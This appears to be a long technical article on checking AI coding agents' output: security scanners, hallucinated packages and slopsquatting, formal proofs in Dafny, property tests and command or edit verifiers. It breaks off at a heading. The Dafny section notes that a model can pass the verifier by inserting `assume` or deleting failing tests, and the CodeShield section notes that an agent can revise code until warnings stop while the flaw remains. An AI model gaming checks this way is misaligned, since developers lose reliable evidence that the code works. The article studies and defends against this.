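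The six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that both worked and resisted the attack, at 25.1%. Each agent therefore wrote working but vulnerable code for at least 48.5% of the tasks.

The benchmark shows that agents seldom avoid the serious mistakes it tests for unprompted, so a scanner would have many flaws to find. However, the result does not mean that half of all agent-written code is insecure. Every task sits at a place where a programmer had already made such a mistake, and the researchers favoured vulnerabilities with large fixes in large projects. The agents were also not told to consider security.

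### What GitHub runs on Copilot's changes

GitHub Copilot's coding agent, which GitHub now calls its cloud agent, takes a task from a developer and returns a pull request. Since October 2025, four tools have examined its new code before it finishes, as described in GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025):

- CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, searches the code for patterns that indicate a vulnerability.
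- Secret scanning looks for access keys, tokens and similar credentials in the text.
- A dependency check compares any package that the agent has added with the GitHub Advisory Database, a list of known vulnerabilities and malicious packages.
- Copilot code review, which uses a language model, reads the change and comments on its quality.

Secret scanning is the simplest of these scans. Many services issue keys in a fixed format, such as a set prefix and length, so a scanner can find them by matching text. A password that a person made up has no fixed format, so it is harder to tell apart from other strings.

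GitHub checks dependencies for malware reports and for vulnerabilities rated High or Critical on CVSS, the standard severity scale, so a package with only a Medium-rated flaw passes.

The agent also runs the project's own tests and its linter, a program that flags style problems and likely mistakes, according to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools* (2026). These checks are all on by default and need no separate security licence. A repository's administrators can switch off individual tools, and GitHub suggests they might do so to make the agent faster or to avoid conflicts with another security product. CodeQL can be slow on some projects. GitHub later cut total validation time by 20% by running the tools in parallel, according to *Copilot cloud agent's validation tools are now 20% faster* (2026).

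In June 2026, GitHub extended the three security scans to other companies' agents that work inside its repositories, including Claude and Codex. The announcement, *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026), claims that the checks had prevented "hundreds" of potential leaks and vulnerabilities since October. It doesn't report how many changes were scanned or how many flaws were missed, so readers can't calculate a detection rate or a false alarm rate. The figure is also tiny compared with the more than 200 million vulnerabilities that GitHub claims to have detected from January to October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026). The larger count probably includes many vulnerabilities in old code that people wrote.

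When one of the tools finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it and reports what it did in the pull request summary, but the fix may fail. The *SecProbe* benchmark (2026) tested whether agents could identify and repair vulnerabilities, and no combination of model and harness completed the repair in more than 30% of its 353 tasks. Average scores ranged from about 51 to 76 out of 100, so many repairs were partial. Copilot's agent may do better because CodeQL has already located the flaw.

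In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), a harness ran a static analyser after each line that a model generated. The warnings helped most when the fix was local, such as replacing one function call with a safer one.

A person makes the final check. Copilot's agent can't approve or merge its own pull request, and the developer who requested the work can't approve it either. In Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix and the question of who owns a bad AI patch* (2026), Marcelo Oliveira, a vice-president at GitHub, said that GitHub is accountable for the quality of the fixes it suggests and that customers decide what to merge. That comes close to treating an insecure suggestion as a product defect, although the customer still has the last chance to catch it.

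### Following user input to a dangerous call

Many vulnerabilities have the same structure: text from an untrusted person reaches an operation that can treat it as instructions. SQL injection is the standard example. SQL is the language in which programs send queries to a database. Suppose an agent writes this code for a web page that lists someone's tasks:

```python
name = request.args["owner"]
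query = "SELECT title FROM tasks WHERE owner = '" + name + "'"
db.execute(query)
```

The first line takes a name from the web address, the second builds a query around it, and the third sends the query to the database. If the name is `Ana`, the query ends in `owner = 'Ana'` and the database returns Ana's tasks. An attacker could enter `' OR '1'='1` instead. The leading quotation mark closes the name early, so the query ends in `owner = '' OR '1'='1'`. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns everyone's tasks.

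CodeQL builds a model of a program and then runs queries on the model. To find a flaw like this one, static analysers generally use taint tracking, which follows untrusted data through the program:

1. The scanner marks the sources, where outside data enters. Here the source is `request.args`.
2. It marks the sinks, where such data could do harm. Here the sink is the query text that `db.execute` receives.
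3. It builds a graph of how values move. `request.args` supplies `name`, `name` becomes part of `query`, and `query` goes to `db.execute`.
4. It searches the graph for a path from a source to a sink that avoids every sanitizer, which is a step that makes the data safe (such as converting it to a number).

In this example the path takes three lines. In a real project it may run through several functions in different files, and a search for suspicious text on a single line would miss it. A scanner can also list the steps of the path, so that a developer or an agent can see where to break it.

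The usual repair is a parameterized query:

```python
db.execute("SELECT title FROM tasks WHERE owner = ?", (name,))
```

The database now receives the query and the name separately and treats the name as data, including any quotation marks. The name still reaches `db.execute`, but as the second argument, which the scanner's rule doesn't count as a sink. This removes the warning and, in this case, the injection flaw too.

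The method's accuracy depends on its lists of sources, sinks and sanitizers. Suppose the project sends its queries through a library function called `run_report`. If the scanner has no entry for that function and can't read its code, it can't follow the data any further and misses the flaw. Conversely, if a developer has written a function that rejects any name containing a quotation mark, a scanner that doesn't recognise it as a sanitizer will raise a false alarm.

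### Flaws that leave no path to follow

The repaired code still has a serious flaw. A user who changes `owner=Ana` to `owner=Ben` in the web address gets Ben's tasks, because the program never checks who is asking. Taint tracking can't detect this because the flaw is a missing check and involves no dangerous call.

A rule requiring a permission check before every query would not solve the problem, because the same code would be correct on a shared noticeboard, where the data is meant to be public. Whether it is a vulnerability depends on who may read whose tasks, and the code doesn't contain that policy. Agents have similar trouble when they write code. Wu and colleagues found that they almost never wrote secure code when security depended on an unstated policy.

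A language model can sometimes infer the access policy from the rest of the project. Peter Stöckli, a security researcher at GitHub, said in Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026) that missing access checks often show up as inconsistencies. For instance, a program may check permissions at several web addresses but not at another that does much the same thing. He said language models are good at finding such mismatches, and his team began its AI-assisted audits with this type of flaw. A new project in which no page checks permissions yet would not have this inconsistency for a model to find.

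GitHub has since added a model-based scan of pull requests, which it describes in *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026). The scan covers languages that CodeQL does not, including PHP and shell scripts. Help Net Security reports that it also looks for flaws in a program's business logic. Its findings are advisory and can't block a merge, even if the project's rules require a clean scan.

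False alarms are one plausible reason for that caution. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) cites the security company Forescout's search for vulnerabilities in networking software. The automated analysis took about 10 hours and produced 312 distinct candidates. Researchers then spent about 80 hours testing and reviewing them, and confirmed 99 (32%).

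The same article reports GitHub's own measurements of Copilot code review, which comes in three tiers. The tiers differ in how many model reviewers read the change and how Copilot combines their findings.

| Tier | Estimated share of issues caught | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 57% | about 4 minutes | $0.19 |
| Balanced | 61% | about 4 minutes | $1.18 |
| Max | 67% | 12 minutes | $7.90 |

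Max costs about 40 times as much as Lite and catches ten percentage points more of the bugs. Of the three tiers, Balanced had the highest share of comments that pointed to real issues, at 75%. These figures cover bugs of every kind, so the detection rate for missing permission checks could be much higher or lower.

### CodeShield and the price of speed

Meta's CodeShield checks model output within a fraction of a second. Meta built it for situations where a scan of several minutes would be too slow. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes it as part of an open-source set of safeguards for agents, which Meta also uses in its own products and systems.

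CodeShield scans code in two stages. The first uses lightweight pattern matching and static analysis and takes about 60 milliseconds. Code that it flags goes through a more thorough analysis, which takes about 300 milliseconds on average, and the rest passes. In Meta's own use, the first stage was enough for about 90% of inputs, which usually took under 70 milliseconds in total, while the other 10% could take more than 300 milliseconds.

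Some of CodeShield's rules are plain text patterns. Others use Semgrep, a tool that matches the structure of code, so they still work if the spacing or a variable's name changes. Together, the rules cover seven programming languages and more than 50 entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software flaw.

Chennabasappa and colleagues report 96% precision and a 79% detection rate. Both figures come from *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), an earlier evaluation in which researchers hand-labelled 50 model-written completions per language as secure or insecure. The sample is small, and the models that wrote the code are now old.

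If half of the labelled completions were insecure, the two figures imply a false alarm rate of about 3%. If only 5% of everyday code is insecure, precision at the same rates would be about 56%.

The two stages also limit what CodeShield can catch. The second stage receives only code that the first has flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch flaws the first stage missed. Running the more thorough second stage on everything might find more flaws, but then every input would take as long as the slowest 10% do now.

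In one scenario from the paper, a coding agent copies an insecure query, much like the one above, from a popular web post. CodeShield rejects each attempt until the agent uses a parameterized query. CodeShield's 79% detection rate means that about one in five insecure samples got through, which doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that it ensures no insecurely constructed SQL query can reach the project. An agent that keeps revising until the warnings stop may also end up with the same flaw in a form that no rule covers.

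The first stage is almost fast enough to run inside an editor, where Google's completion tool had roughly 60 milliseconds to check names and types. The second stage would be too slow for completions, but few people would notice the delay if it ran before an agent's edit.

### Packages that models invent

Scanning a project's own code reveals little about the packages it installs, and models sometimes name packages that don't exist. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) measured how often this happens. The researchers had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, then checked the package names against the PyPI and npm registries. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different names.

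In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models, released between October 2025 and March 2026. Across 199,840 answers, invented names made up between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages the models mentioned. The one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer an outlier at 4.80%. Commercial models had barely improved in two years. Between 2.15% and 3.39% of the answers contained at least one invented package.

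Earlier versions of the study overcounted invented package names because they treated import names, such as `dateutil`, as package names. They counted correct code as an error whenever a library's import name differed from its registry name. Churilov removed these cases in November 2026 and checked the remaining names against the live registries, and every model's rate of invented names fell by about a fifth. A name stayed on the list if a model had suggested installing it, because pip fetches the package with that exact name.

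The results may not apply to coding agents. The models answered from memory, whereas an agent can search the registry or read the error when an installation fails. Stronger models have also come out since. However, the prompts had been public since January 2025 and may have been in the models' training data, which would make the measured rates better than they would be on new prompts.

In slopsquatting, an attacker asks models for code, collects the package names they invent, and publishes a malicious package under one of them. A developer who later installs that package because a model invented the same name gets the attacker's code. Registration is free, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews a first upload. The model queries for a study of this size cost about $1,160. All five models invented the same 104 names, so a single package could reach customers of several vendors, although the registries'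 rules block some of those names.

So far, few people seem to have registered packages under names that models invent. Of the 2,282 invented names, 25 (1.1%) had a package about six months later, and at least one of those packages carried malware. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others. The list of 104 shared names was accidentally public for those six months, but only one of them gained a package, about the same rate as for the unpublished names. The groups were too small to rule out a modest effect from publishing the list.

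A more immediate problem may be that the models suggested at least 23 package names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it. Two or more of these could have entered the training data as ordinary packages, since that data can't include removals that happened after training.

### Why it isn't enough that a package exists

Checking whether a package name exists in the registry prevents little harm. If the name doesn't exist, the installation would have failed anyway, so the check mainly saves time. If an attacker has already registered the name, the check passes and the attacker's package is installed.

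In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a study of small models that run on a developer's own machine, half of the package names the models invented already existed on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes. Churilov's study treats a name as invented only if no package had it when the model produced it, so its rates of 3.6% to 5.0% exclude names that attackers had already registered.

A better check asks what is known about the package behind the name.

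| Evidence | Reason to hold the installation | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Age | The package first appeared a few days ago | A malicious package whose owner waited |
| Publisher | The account has no history, or isn't the one expected | Malware from a trusted maintainer's stolen account |
| Advisories | A database lists the package as malicious or vulnerable | Anything that nobody has reported yet |

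A package's age is easy to look up because npm publishes a creation date and PyPI publishes the time of each upload. A rule that held back packages less than a month old would give other people time to discover malware in them. It would also flag every legitimate new package, so referring flagged packages to a person would be better than rejecting them outright.

Publisher data is most useful on npm, where an organisation can own a package-name prefix. Only the makers of Ember, a web framework, can publish a package whose name starts with `@ember/`, so an invented name with that prefix is harmless. PyPI has no such prefixes, so a check there can only look at the publishing account's other packages and compare the project's links with the library's official site.

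Checking packages against advisories catches known threats with few false alarms. It would also catch a removed malicious package republished under the same name, if the old report still applied. The dependency check that GitHub describes for Copilot's agent relies on advisories, so a newly registered slopsquatting package would pass it until someone reported the malware.

GitHub's scans may run only after Copilot's agent has installed a package for its tests. The agent works behind a firewall that restricts its internet access, which limits what a malicious installation script could send out. An agent on a developer's laptop may have no such firewall, so in that case the package has to be looked up before `pip install` runs.

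## Testing or proving that suggested code does what was asked

Code can call real functions and install safe packages but still do the wrong thing, like the version of `parse_deadline` that reads 05/03/2026 as 3 May instead of 5 March. Given a specification, software can test the code against it on selected inputs or try to prove that the code meets it on every input.

Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*. They built a VS Code extension for Dafny, a programming language in which developers write specifications next to the code. A program called a verifier tries to prove that the code meets these specifications. In the extension, a language model writes the specification, and the code in the editor changes automatically only if the proof succeeds.

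### How a proof covers every input

This Dafny function returns the largest element of a list:

```
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
{
  m := a[0];
  for i := 1 to a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
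  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
  }
}
```

The function starts with the first element and replaces it whenever it reaches a larger one. The `requires`, `ensures` and `invariant` lines are annotations for the verifier and have no effect when the program runs.

A precondition (`requires`) must be true before the function starts. Here the list can't be empty, because an empty list has no largest element. A postcondition (`ensures`) must be true when the function finishes. Here the postconditions are that no element is larger than `m` and that `m` is in the list.

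The verifier can't follow the loop pass by pass, because the list could have any length. It relies instead on a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and after every pass. In this case, the invariant is that `m` is the largest of the elements read so far. The proof has three steps:

1. Before the first pass, the function has read only `a[0]`, and `m` equals `a[0]`, so the invariant holds.
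2. If the invariant holds before a pass, it also holds afterward. Either the new element is larger and becomes `m`, or `m` is still the largest.
3. When the loop ends, the function has read the whole list, so the invariant implies both postconditions.

Dafny turns each step into a logical formula and passes it to Z3, a solver that looks for values that would break the step. If Z3 proves that no such values exist, the step holds for lists of every length.

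### What the Dafny assistant does

The assistant starts with existing code, a comment describing its purpose, and some tests. A model adds annotations, and a verifier checks them. If the proof fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again, up to a set limit. If no attempt succeeds, the assistant shows the developer the version that came closest.

A proof can fail even when the code is correct, because the annotations may be wrong or Z3 may need a proof helper, an extra statement that helps it find the proof. For example, Dafny may fail to confirm that 10 is not prime until someone adds the line `assert 10 % 2 == 0`.

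The tests guard against a specification that is too weak. Suppose the model wrote only the first postcondition for `Largest`. The proof would succeed, but it would also succeed for a function that returned a number larger than anything in the list. Dafny checks the tests using only the function's preconditions and postconditions, not its code. It can't prove from the first postcondition that the result for `[4, 9, 2]` is 9, because 10 would also satisfy that postcondition, so the test fails. Faria and colleagues examined 165 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 and found seven in which the function passed but the tests revealed a weak or missing postcondition.

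The evaluation of the method used 110 programs, averaging about 23 lines of code. The programs did things like searching a list, sorting it or checking whether a number is prime. The table shows the share that each model annotated successfully.

| Model | First attempt | Within 5 attempts | Within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together | 47.3% | 94.5% | 98.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.5% | 90.0% | 96.4% |
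| GPT-5.2 | 30.0% | 75.5% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.8% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4 (from 2023) | 17.3% | 30.9% | 34.5% |

The pair of models solved 108 programs, each within eight attempts. Both programs they failed to solve required long chains of intermediate results. Difficult proofs were a bigger obstacle than slightly longer programs. Across all the models, each additional proof helper in the human solution reduced the odds of success by about 44%, compared with about 7% for each additional line of code.

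The researchers also compared the generated preconditions and postconditions with expert-written ones. The two sets were logically equivalent for 106 of the 110 programs. Of the other four generated sets, three allowed inputs that the comment had ruled out, and one required a search to return the first match when the comment allowed any match. All four matched the code's behavior, so the model had apparently described the code instead of the request. Claude corrected all four after tests that ought to fail were added.

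In a very small study, seven master's students with six weeks of Dafny experience succeeded at 85.7% of tasks with the assistant and 42.1% without it, and their average time fell from 11.1 minutes to 6.2. Developers who had never used Dafny might struggle more when a proof failed.

A model can also get code past the verifier without proving it correct. It can use Dafny's `assume` command, which makes the verifier accept a statement without proof, or delete a test that causes an error. The instructions to the model forbid both, but Faria and colleagues still recommend that people inspect the results. A gate could automate part of this inspection by rejecting any change to the original code or tests.

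### Running code on many inputs

Property-based testing provides weaker evidence than a proof, but it works in ordinary languages such as Python. Someone writes a property, a rule that should hold for every valid input. A tool then generates many random inputs, runs the code on each, and checks whether the rule holds.

Amazon's Kiro editor identifies which written requirements it can test and turns them into properties, as Kiro's *Correctness with Property-based tests* explains. The requirements follow a fixed sentence pattern called EARS, such as "WHEN a user marks a car as a favorite, THE System SHALL show it in that user's list." A conventional test might have one user add one car, whereas the property test tries hundreds or thousands of combinations, including users with unusual characters in their names.

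When an input breaks the rule, the tool shrinks it to the smallest input that still fails, so a list of 1,000 cars might become a list of two. Kiro can then change the code on its own, or let the developer decide whether to fix the code, the test or the requirement. These tests are optional by default, so an agent can finish its task without running any.

Kiro's *Property-Based Testing Caught a Security Bug I Never Would Have Found* describes a test of a chat application that stored access keys. The test checked that a saved key came back unchanged. It failed on the 75th attempt, revealing that the code mishandled prototypes, the objects from which other JavaScript objects inherit. Stopping after 50 attempts would have missed the bug.

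The result also depends on the property. This one, written for a Python tool called Hypothesis, requires a sorting function to return numbers in ascending order:

```python
@given(lists(integers()))
def test_order(numbers):
    result = my_sort(numbers)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(result, result[1:]))
```

The following function is wrong but passes every time:

```python
def my_sort(numbers):
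    return sorted(set(numbers))
```

Converting the list to a set discards repeated numbers, so `[3, 1, 3]` becomes `[1, 3]`. That result passes the test because it is in ascending order. A function that always returned an empty list would also pass, because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

In *The Specification Spectrum*, Livshits uses the same ordering property to show the advantage of properties over examples. His two examples, which sort `[1, 3, 2]` and `[1, 0, -5]`, would catch the function that returns an empty list. But neither contains a repeated number, so the function that discards duplicates would pass both examples and also satisfy the property.

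A second property fixes this:

```python
assert Counter(result) == Counter(numbers)
```

`Counter` records how often each number occurs, so the result must now contain each number as many times as the input does. The tool would probably find a failing list quickly and shrink it to `[0, 0]`. Together, the two properties fully define correct sorting for whole numbers, but a function that failed only on lists of more than 10,000 numbers would probably still pass.

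Models can write useful properties. In *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, Holloway, Wang and colleagues found that 2.8% to 15.3% of model-written programs that had passed their unit tests failed a model-written property. A failure doesn't always mean the tested program is wrong, though. In a manual audit, 26% of the failures exposed bugs in the benchmarks' own reference solutions.

### The specification has to come from somewhere

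Most requests to an agent are less clearly defined than sorting. Livshits argues that developers leave so much unsaid that the model has to guess what they want, and that formal proof doesn't remove this problem. Someone still has to write a complete specification, which for an ordinary application can be longer and harder to write than the program. Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) likewise disputes that specification documents are simpler than code.

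Brooker (2025) notes that developers rarely receive a finished specification and instead ask questions as they go, such as whether a "daily average" means the mean or the median. He thinks a conversation with a model can build a specification in the same way. This avoids writing the whole specification in advance, but it settles only the questions that somebody thinks to ask.

Even experts can overlook a gap in a short specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a Dafny specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and forbade repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. An automated check found the gap by replacing the correct outputs of known tests with wrong ones and checking whether the specification rejected them.

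### When the tests repeat the code's mistake

Letting the model write the specification saves work, but the model may misread the request in the same way in both the code and the specification. For example, if the developer means 05/03/2026 to be 5 March, the model may write a `parse_deadline` that reads it as 3 May and a test that expects 3 May. The developer then sees a passing test for code that returns the wrong date.

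Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how often a model's tests catch its own mistakes. They had five models write solutions to programming tasks and kept the solutions that ran but gave some wrong answers. Each model then wrote tests both in the same conversation, after the faulty code, and in a fresh conversation that contained only the task description. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty code and passed on a correct solution.

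Tests that the models wrote after seeing the code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the description alone. All five models did worse when shown the code. Asking them to reason step by step or to check their own tests did not close the gap. The researchers deliberately chose faults that were hard to expose, so both rates would probably be higher for ordinary mistakes.

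Coverage, the share of the code's lines that the tests run, did not reveal the problem. Tests written after the code covered at least 95% of its lines on average for every model. The tests probably ran the faulty code but expected the wrong answer. In an example from *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), faulty Java code compared two different types of text object, so the comparison always returned false. The model treated this as the intended behaviour and wrote a test that required it.

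Holloway and colleagues found less reason to worry about using the same model to write both the code and the tests. When they had different models write properties for each other's programs, the failure rates did not depend on models testing their own code less strictly. Both results make sense if the main problem is that the model sees the faulty code before writing the tests, rather than which model writes them. In that case, a vendor could easily improve the tests by having the model write them before the code, or in a separate conversation that contains only the request. But even those tests missed three-quarters of the faults, and a separate conversation helps little if the model tends to interpret an ambiguous request the same way every time.

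### Asking the developer to confirm an example

Lahiri argues that only the user can say whether a specification is right, so a tool should ask the user informative questions. His example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. For `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]`, this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, or removing every number that appears more than once, which gives `[1, 3, 4]`.

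TiCoder, a research tool that Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, looks for the example that best separates such readings. A model writes several versions of the code and several tests, and the tool runs every test on every version. If *p* versions pass a test and *q* fail it, the test's score is

score = min(*p*, *q*) / max(*p*, *q*).

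Suppose six of ten versions keep one copy of each number and four remove all repeated numbers. A test that expects `[1, 2, 3, 4]` scores 4/6, or about 0.67. A test on `[1, 2]`, which has no duplicates, scores 0 because all ten versions pass. TiCoder therefore shows the developer the first test. The developer answers yes, no, or that the input isn't valid, and the tool discards the versions inconsistent with the answer. A yes or no eliminates at least four of the ten.

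In a study of 15 programmers, participants correctly judged whether AI-written code was right 84% of the time with TiCoder, up from 40% without it. In a larger test with simulated users, the share of tasks for which the tool's first choice of code was correct rose by about 46 percentage points within five questions. The simulated users took their answers from a correct solution, so they never made a mistake. The models in both experiments are also now old. TiCoder depends on the generated versions of the code behaving differently. If all ten read 05/03/2026 as 3 May, no test separates them, so the tool won't ask about the date.

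Kiro applies a similar idea before any code exists. According to Kiro's *Requirements analysis*, a model translates each requirement into formal logic several times, and a solver groups the translations that mean the same thing. If there are two main groups, Kiro asks the developer to choose between them. For the requirement "remove the record", it asks whether the record should be deleted entirely or hidden from users and kept for audit.

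Developers can let a model answer these questions for them, but then the specification again depends on the model's guess. Kiro also adds requirements of its own, so the developer needs to read the revised list. In the example, it added a sensible rule against deleting a rental property that has active leases.

### What these methods cost and where they are practical

None of these methods is fast enough for completions. They are more useful before an agent's edit takes effect or before a merge.

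| Method | Waiting time | Work for the developer | Most practical for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property-based tests | About a second for 1,000 runs of a function that takes a millisecond | Checking that the properties are right and strong enough | Functions with a clear rule, such as sorting, converting data, or saving and loading it |
| Proof with the Dafny assistant | About 25 seconds per attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 | Writing good tests and dealing with failed proofs | Small algorithms whose failure would be expensive |
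| Confirming examples | However long it takes to answer a few questions | Judging whether each example is right | Short functions with results that a person can check by eye |

Property-based tests become slow when each run has to start other software. If a run takes half a second because it needs a database, 1,000 runs take more than eight minutes. Writing good properties can also take a lot of work. In a conference keynote, Kim (2026) described a project that needed about 80 hand-coded checks.

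Each attempt with the Dafny assistant costs about 4 cents in model fees, much less than the developer's time. The larger obstacle is that the code has to be written in Dafny, which few projects use. Dafny can translate its programs into languages such as Java and JavaScript, so a team could use it for one critical component and write the rest as usual.

Proof has worked on larger systems, but with considerable manual effort. Livshits lists several verified projects with tens of thousands of lines of code. Lahiri points to 3DGen, which turned the written standards for 20 network formats into verified parsers, the programs that read incoming data. A parser is a good candidate for proof because its standard already specifies in detail what it should accept. Most of an agent's work in 2026 involves code that depends on databases, outside services and libraries that nobody has verified. For that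 code, tests written from the request and a few examples confirmed by the developer are more realistic than a proof.

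## Checking that a command or edit can be carried out as written

An agent can work out the right change to a file and still damage the file, because it has to describe the change in a form the harness can apply. For example, an instruction to replace line 40 changes the wrong line if the intended line has moved to 41. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested fast, rule-based checks that look for such problems just before a command runs or an edit takes effect. These checks test only whether the harness can carry out the action as written and whether the action's target is unambiguous.

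### Success, clean failure and silent failure

Althoubi sorts every trial into three outcomes. In a success, the action has its intended effect. In a clean failure, a check blocks the action or the action doesn't take effect, and the agent gets a message it can respond to. In a silent failure, the action has the wrong effect and raises no error, so neither the agent nor the developer has a reason to look for damage.

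Silent failures are hard to count because they don't appear in error logs. Althoubi therefore defined the correct result before running anything. For edits, Althoubi created the finished file first, derived an edit instruction from it, simulated a change in the original file, such as an extra line near the top, and then applied the instruction. If the result differed from the finished file, the edit had failed, regardless of what the editing tool reported.

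A check can also abstain (give no verdict) when its evidence is unclear. When Althoubi's check abstains, it lets a command through, perhaps with a warning, but refuses an edit. The difference makes sense because a faulty command usually produces an error message when it runs, whereas a misplaced edit often doesn't.

Two numbers describe the resulting trade-off. Applicability is the share of all actions that the check admits and that succeed. Safety is

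safety = 1 − (silent failures / admitted actions).

A check that refused everything would cause no silent failures, but its applicability would be zero.

### Checking syntax, programs and options

The command verifier runs three checks:

1. **Syntax.** The command `bash -n` makes Bash, a common shell, parse a command without running it. This catches faults such as an unclosed quotation mark.
2. **Program.** The `which` tool looks for the named program on the machine. This catches a misspelling such as `pyhton`.
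3. **Options.** Options are switches that change what a program does, such as `-l` in `ls -l`. The verifier compares each one with a list extracted from the program's help text and manual, with separate lists for subcommands such as `git commit`.

The checks typically take about 2.6 milliseconds per command. The first check of a program can take a few seconds while the verifier builds the option list. If it can't extract any options, it abstains.

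The benchmark has 9,930 commands for 482 programs. The 1,986 valid ones come from tldr, a human-maintained collection of example commands. Althoubi altered commands to produce 1,986 invalid ones in each of four classes: a program that doesn't exist, broken syntax, an invented long option (such as `--everything`), and an invented short option (such as `-Q`).

| Checks used | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
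|---|---|---|
| All three | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| All three, abstaining on unclear options | 95.8% | 7.0% |
| Syntax, program and long options | 73.5% | 2.3% |
| Syntax and program | 50.0% | 0% |

All 198 false alarms were real options missing from the extracted lists. In about 59 of them, a single dash preceded several characters. This form is ambiguous because the characters can be separate options, like the three in `ls -lah` (an example from *The Command Line GUIde*, 2025), or a single option, as in `find . -name`. Abstaining on this form lowers the false alarm rate from 10.0% to 7.0%.

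The detection rate stays the same only because none of the benchmark's invented options has this form. If a model invented `-recursive`, the abstaining verifier would let it through.

Althoubi suggests a gate that blocks commands with broken syntax or missing programs but only warns the agent about suspicious options. Even the blocking checks can be wrong. `bash -n` rejects an incomplete fragment that the agent means to finish later, and `which` doesn't find shortcuts a user has defined in the shell, so the gate should abstain in both cases.

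### Why "half of all errors" is not a field estimate

The syntax and program checks catch half the errors because Althoubi made four error classes of equal size, two of which are broken syntax and missing programs. If invented options had made up 90% of the invalid commands, these checks would have caught 10% of the errors.

Their perfect scores on those two classes were also guaranteed, because Althoubi confirmed that the altered commands were invalid using `bash -n` and `which`, the same tools the verifier runs. The paper calls the confirming tests independent of the verifier, which is hard to accept. The invented options were likewise counted as invalid because they were absent from lists of options extracted from help texts and manuals, which the verifier also relies on. The verifier detected 91.6% of them, close to the 91.1% of programs for which it had a list.

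The false alarm rate is more informative because people wrote the valid commands for other purposes. But as with CodeShield, precision would probably be much lower in everyday use. If 5% of commands were invalid instead of the benchmark's 80%, the abstaining verifier's precision would fall from 98% to about 42%.

Broken syntax makes up 20% of Althoubi's benchmark, but field data suggest that it is far rarer in practice. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 47,828 shell commands that Claude Code and Codex ran for six developers on Windows. They attributed only 84 failures, under 0.2% of the commands, to Bash or Python code that was malformed when the model wrote it. In another agent benchmark, *STAGE-Claw* (2026), missing files, paths or other resources caused 27.3% of failed shell calls, and none of Althoubi's three checks tests for a missing file.

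Althoubi tested only 42 commands and 9 edits from a real model, a version of Claude. All of them were valid, so the sample can't show how many real errors the checks would catch.

Many invalid commands would fail cleanly without a check, because Bash reports a missing program and most programs reject an unknown option. Checking first is more useful when one line contains several commands. For example, `mv config.yml old.yml; pyhton migrate.py` moves the configuration file before Bash reaches the misspelled name. The verifier can't catch an option that exists but does something other than what the agent intended. For instance, an agent that wants the first 20 lines of a file might run `head -c 20`, which prints the first 20 bytes.

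Vendors can also reduce command and edit errors by giving agents narrower tools. In *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026), replacing free-form shell commands with constrained operations cut wrong-syntax errors by 99% and faulty edits by 88% for one model, Qwen3Coder-30B.

### An edit to a file that has shifted by one line

Suppose an agent reads this file, in which `notify` sends a message and accepts an optional title:

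```
1  from mail import notify
2
3  def close_task(task):
4      task.done = True
5      task.save()
6      notify(task.owner)
```

The agent wants the message to include the task's title, so it generates an instruction to replace line 6 with `notify(task.owner, task.title)`. Before the harness applies the edit, the developer adds `import logging` at the top. Every line moves down by one, and line 6 is now `task.save()`. The edit produces this:

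```
1  import logging
2  from mail import notify
3
4  def close_task(task):
5      task.done = True
6      notify(task.owner, task.title)
7      notify(task.owner)
```

The file is still valid Python, and the edit tool reports success. But closing a task now sends its owner two messages and never saves the change.

An edit that quotes the old code avoids this. The agent asks the harness to replace `notify(task.owner)`, and the harness finds that text on line 7 and changes the right line. If the developer had rewritten that line as well, the search would have found nothing, and the agent would have received an error message.

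Files change in the ordinary course of work. antirez, a programmer building a coding agent, mentions users who edit the same file as the agent or switch to another branch, a parallel version of the project. An agent's own earlier edits can also move the lines below them.

Models also get line numbers wrong when the file has not changed. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) found that edits located only by line number were much less accurate than full rewrites of the code, even when the model saw a numbered copy of the file.

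### How edit formats compare

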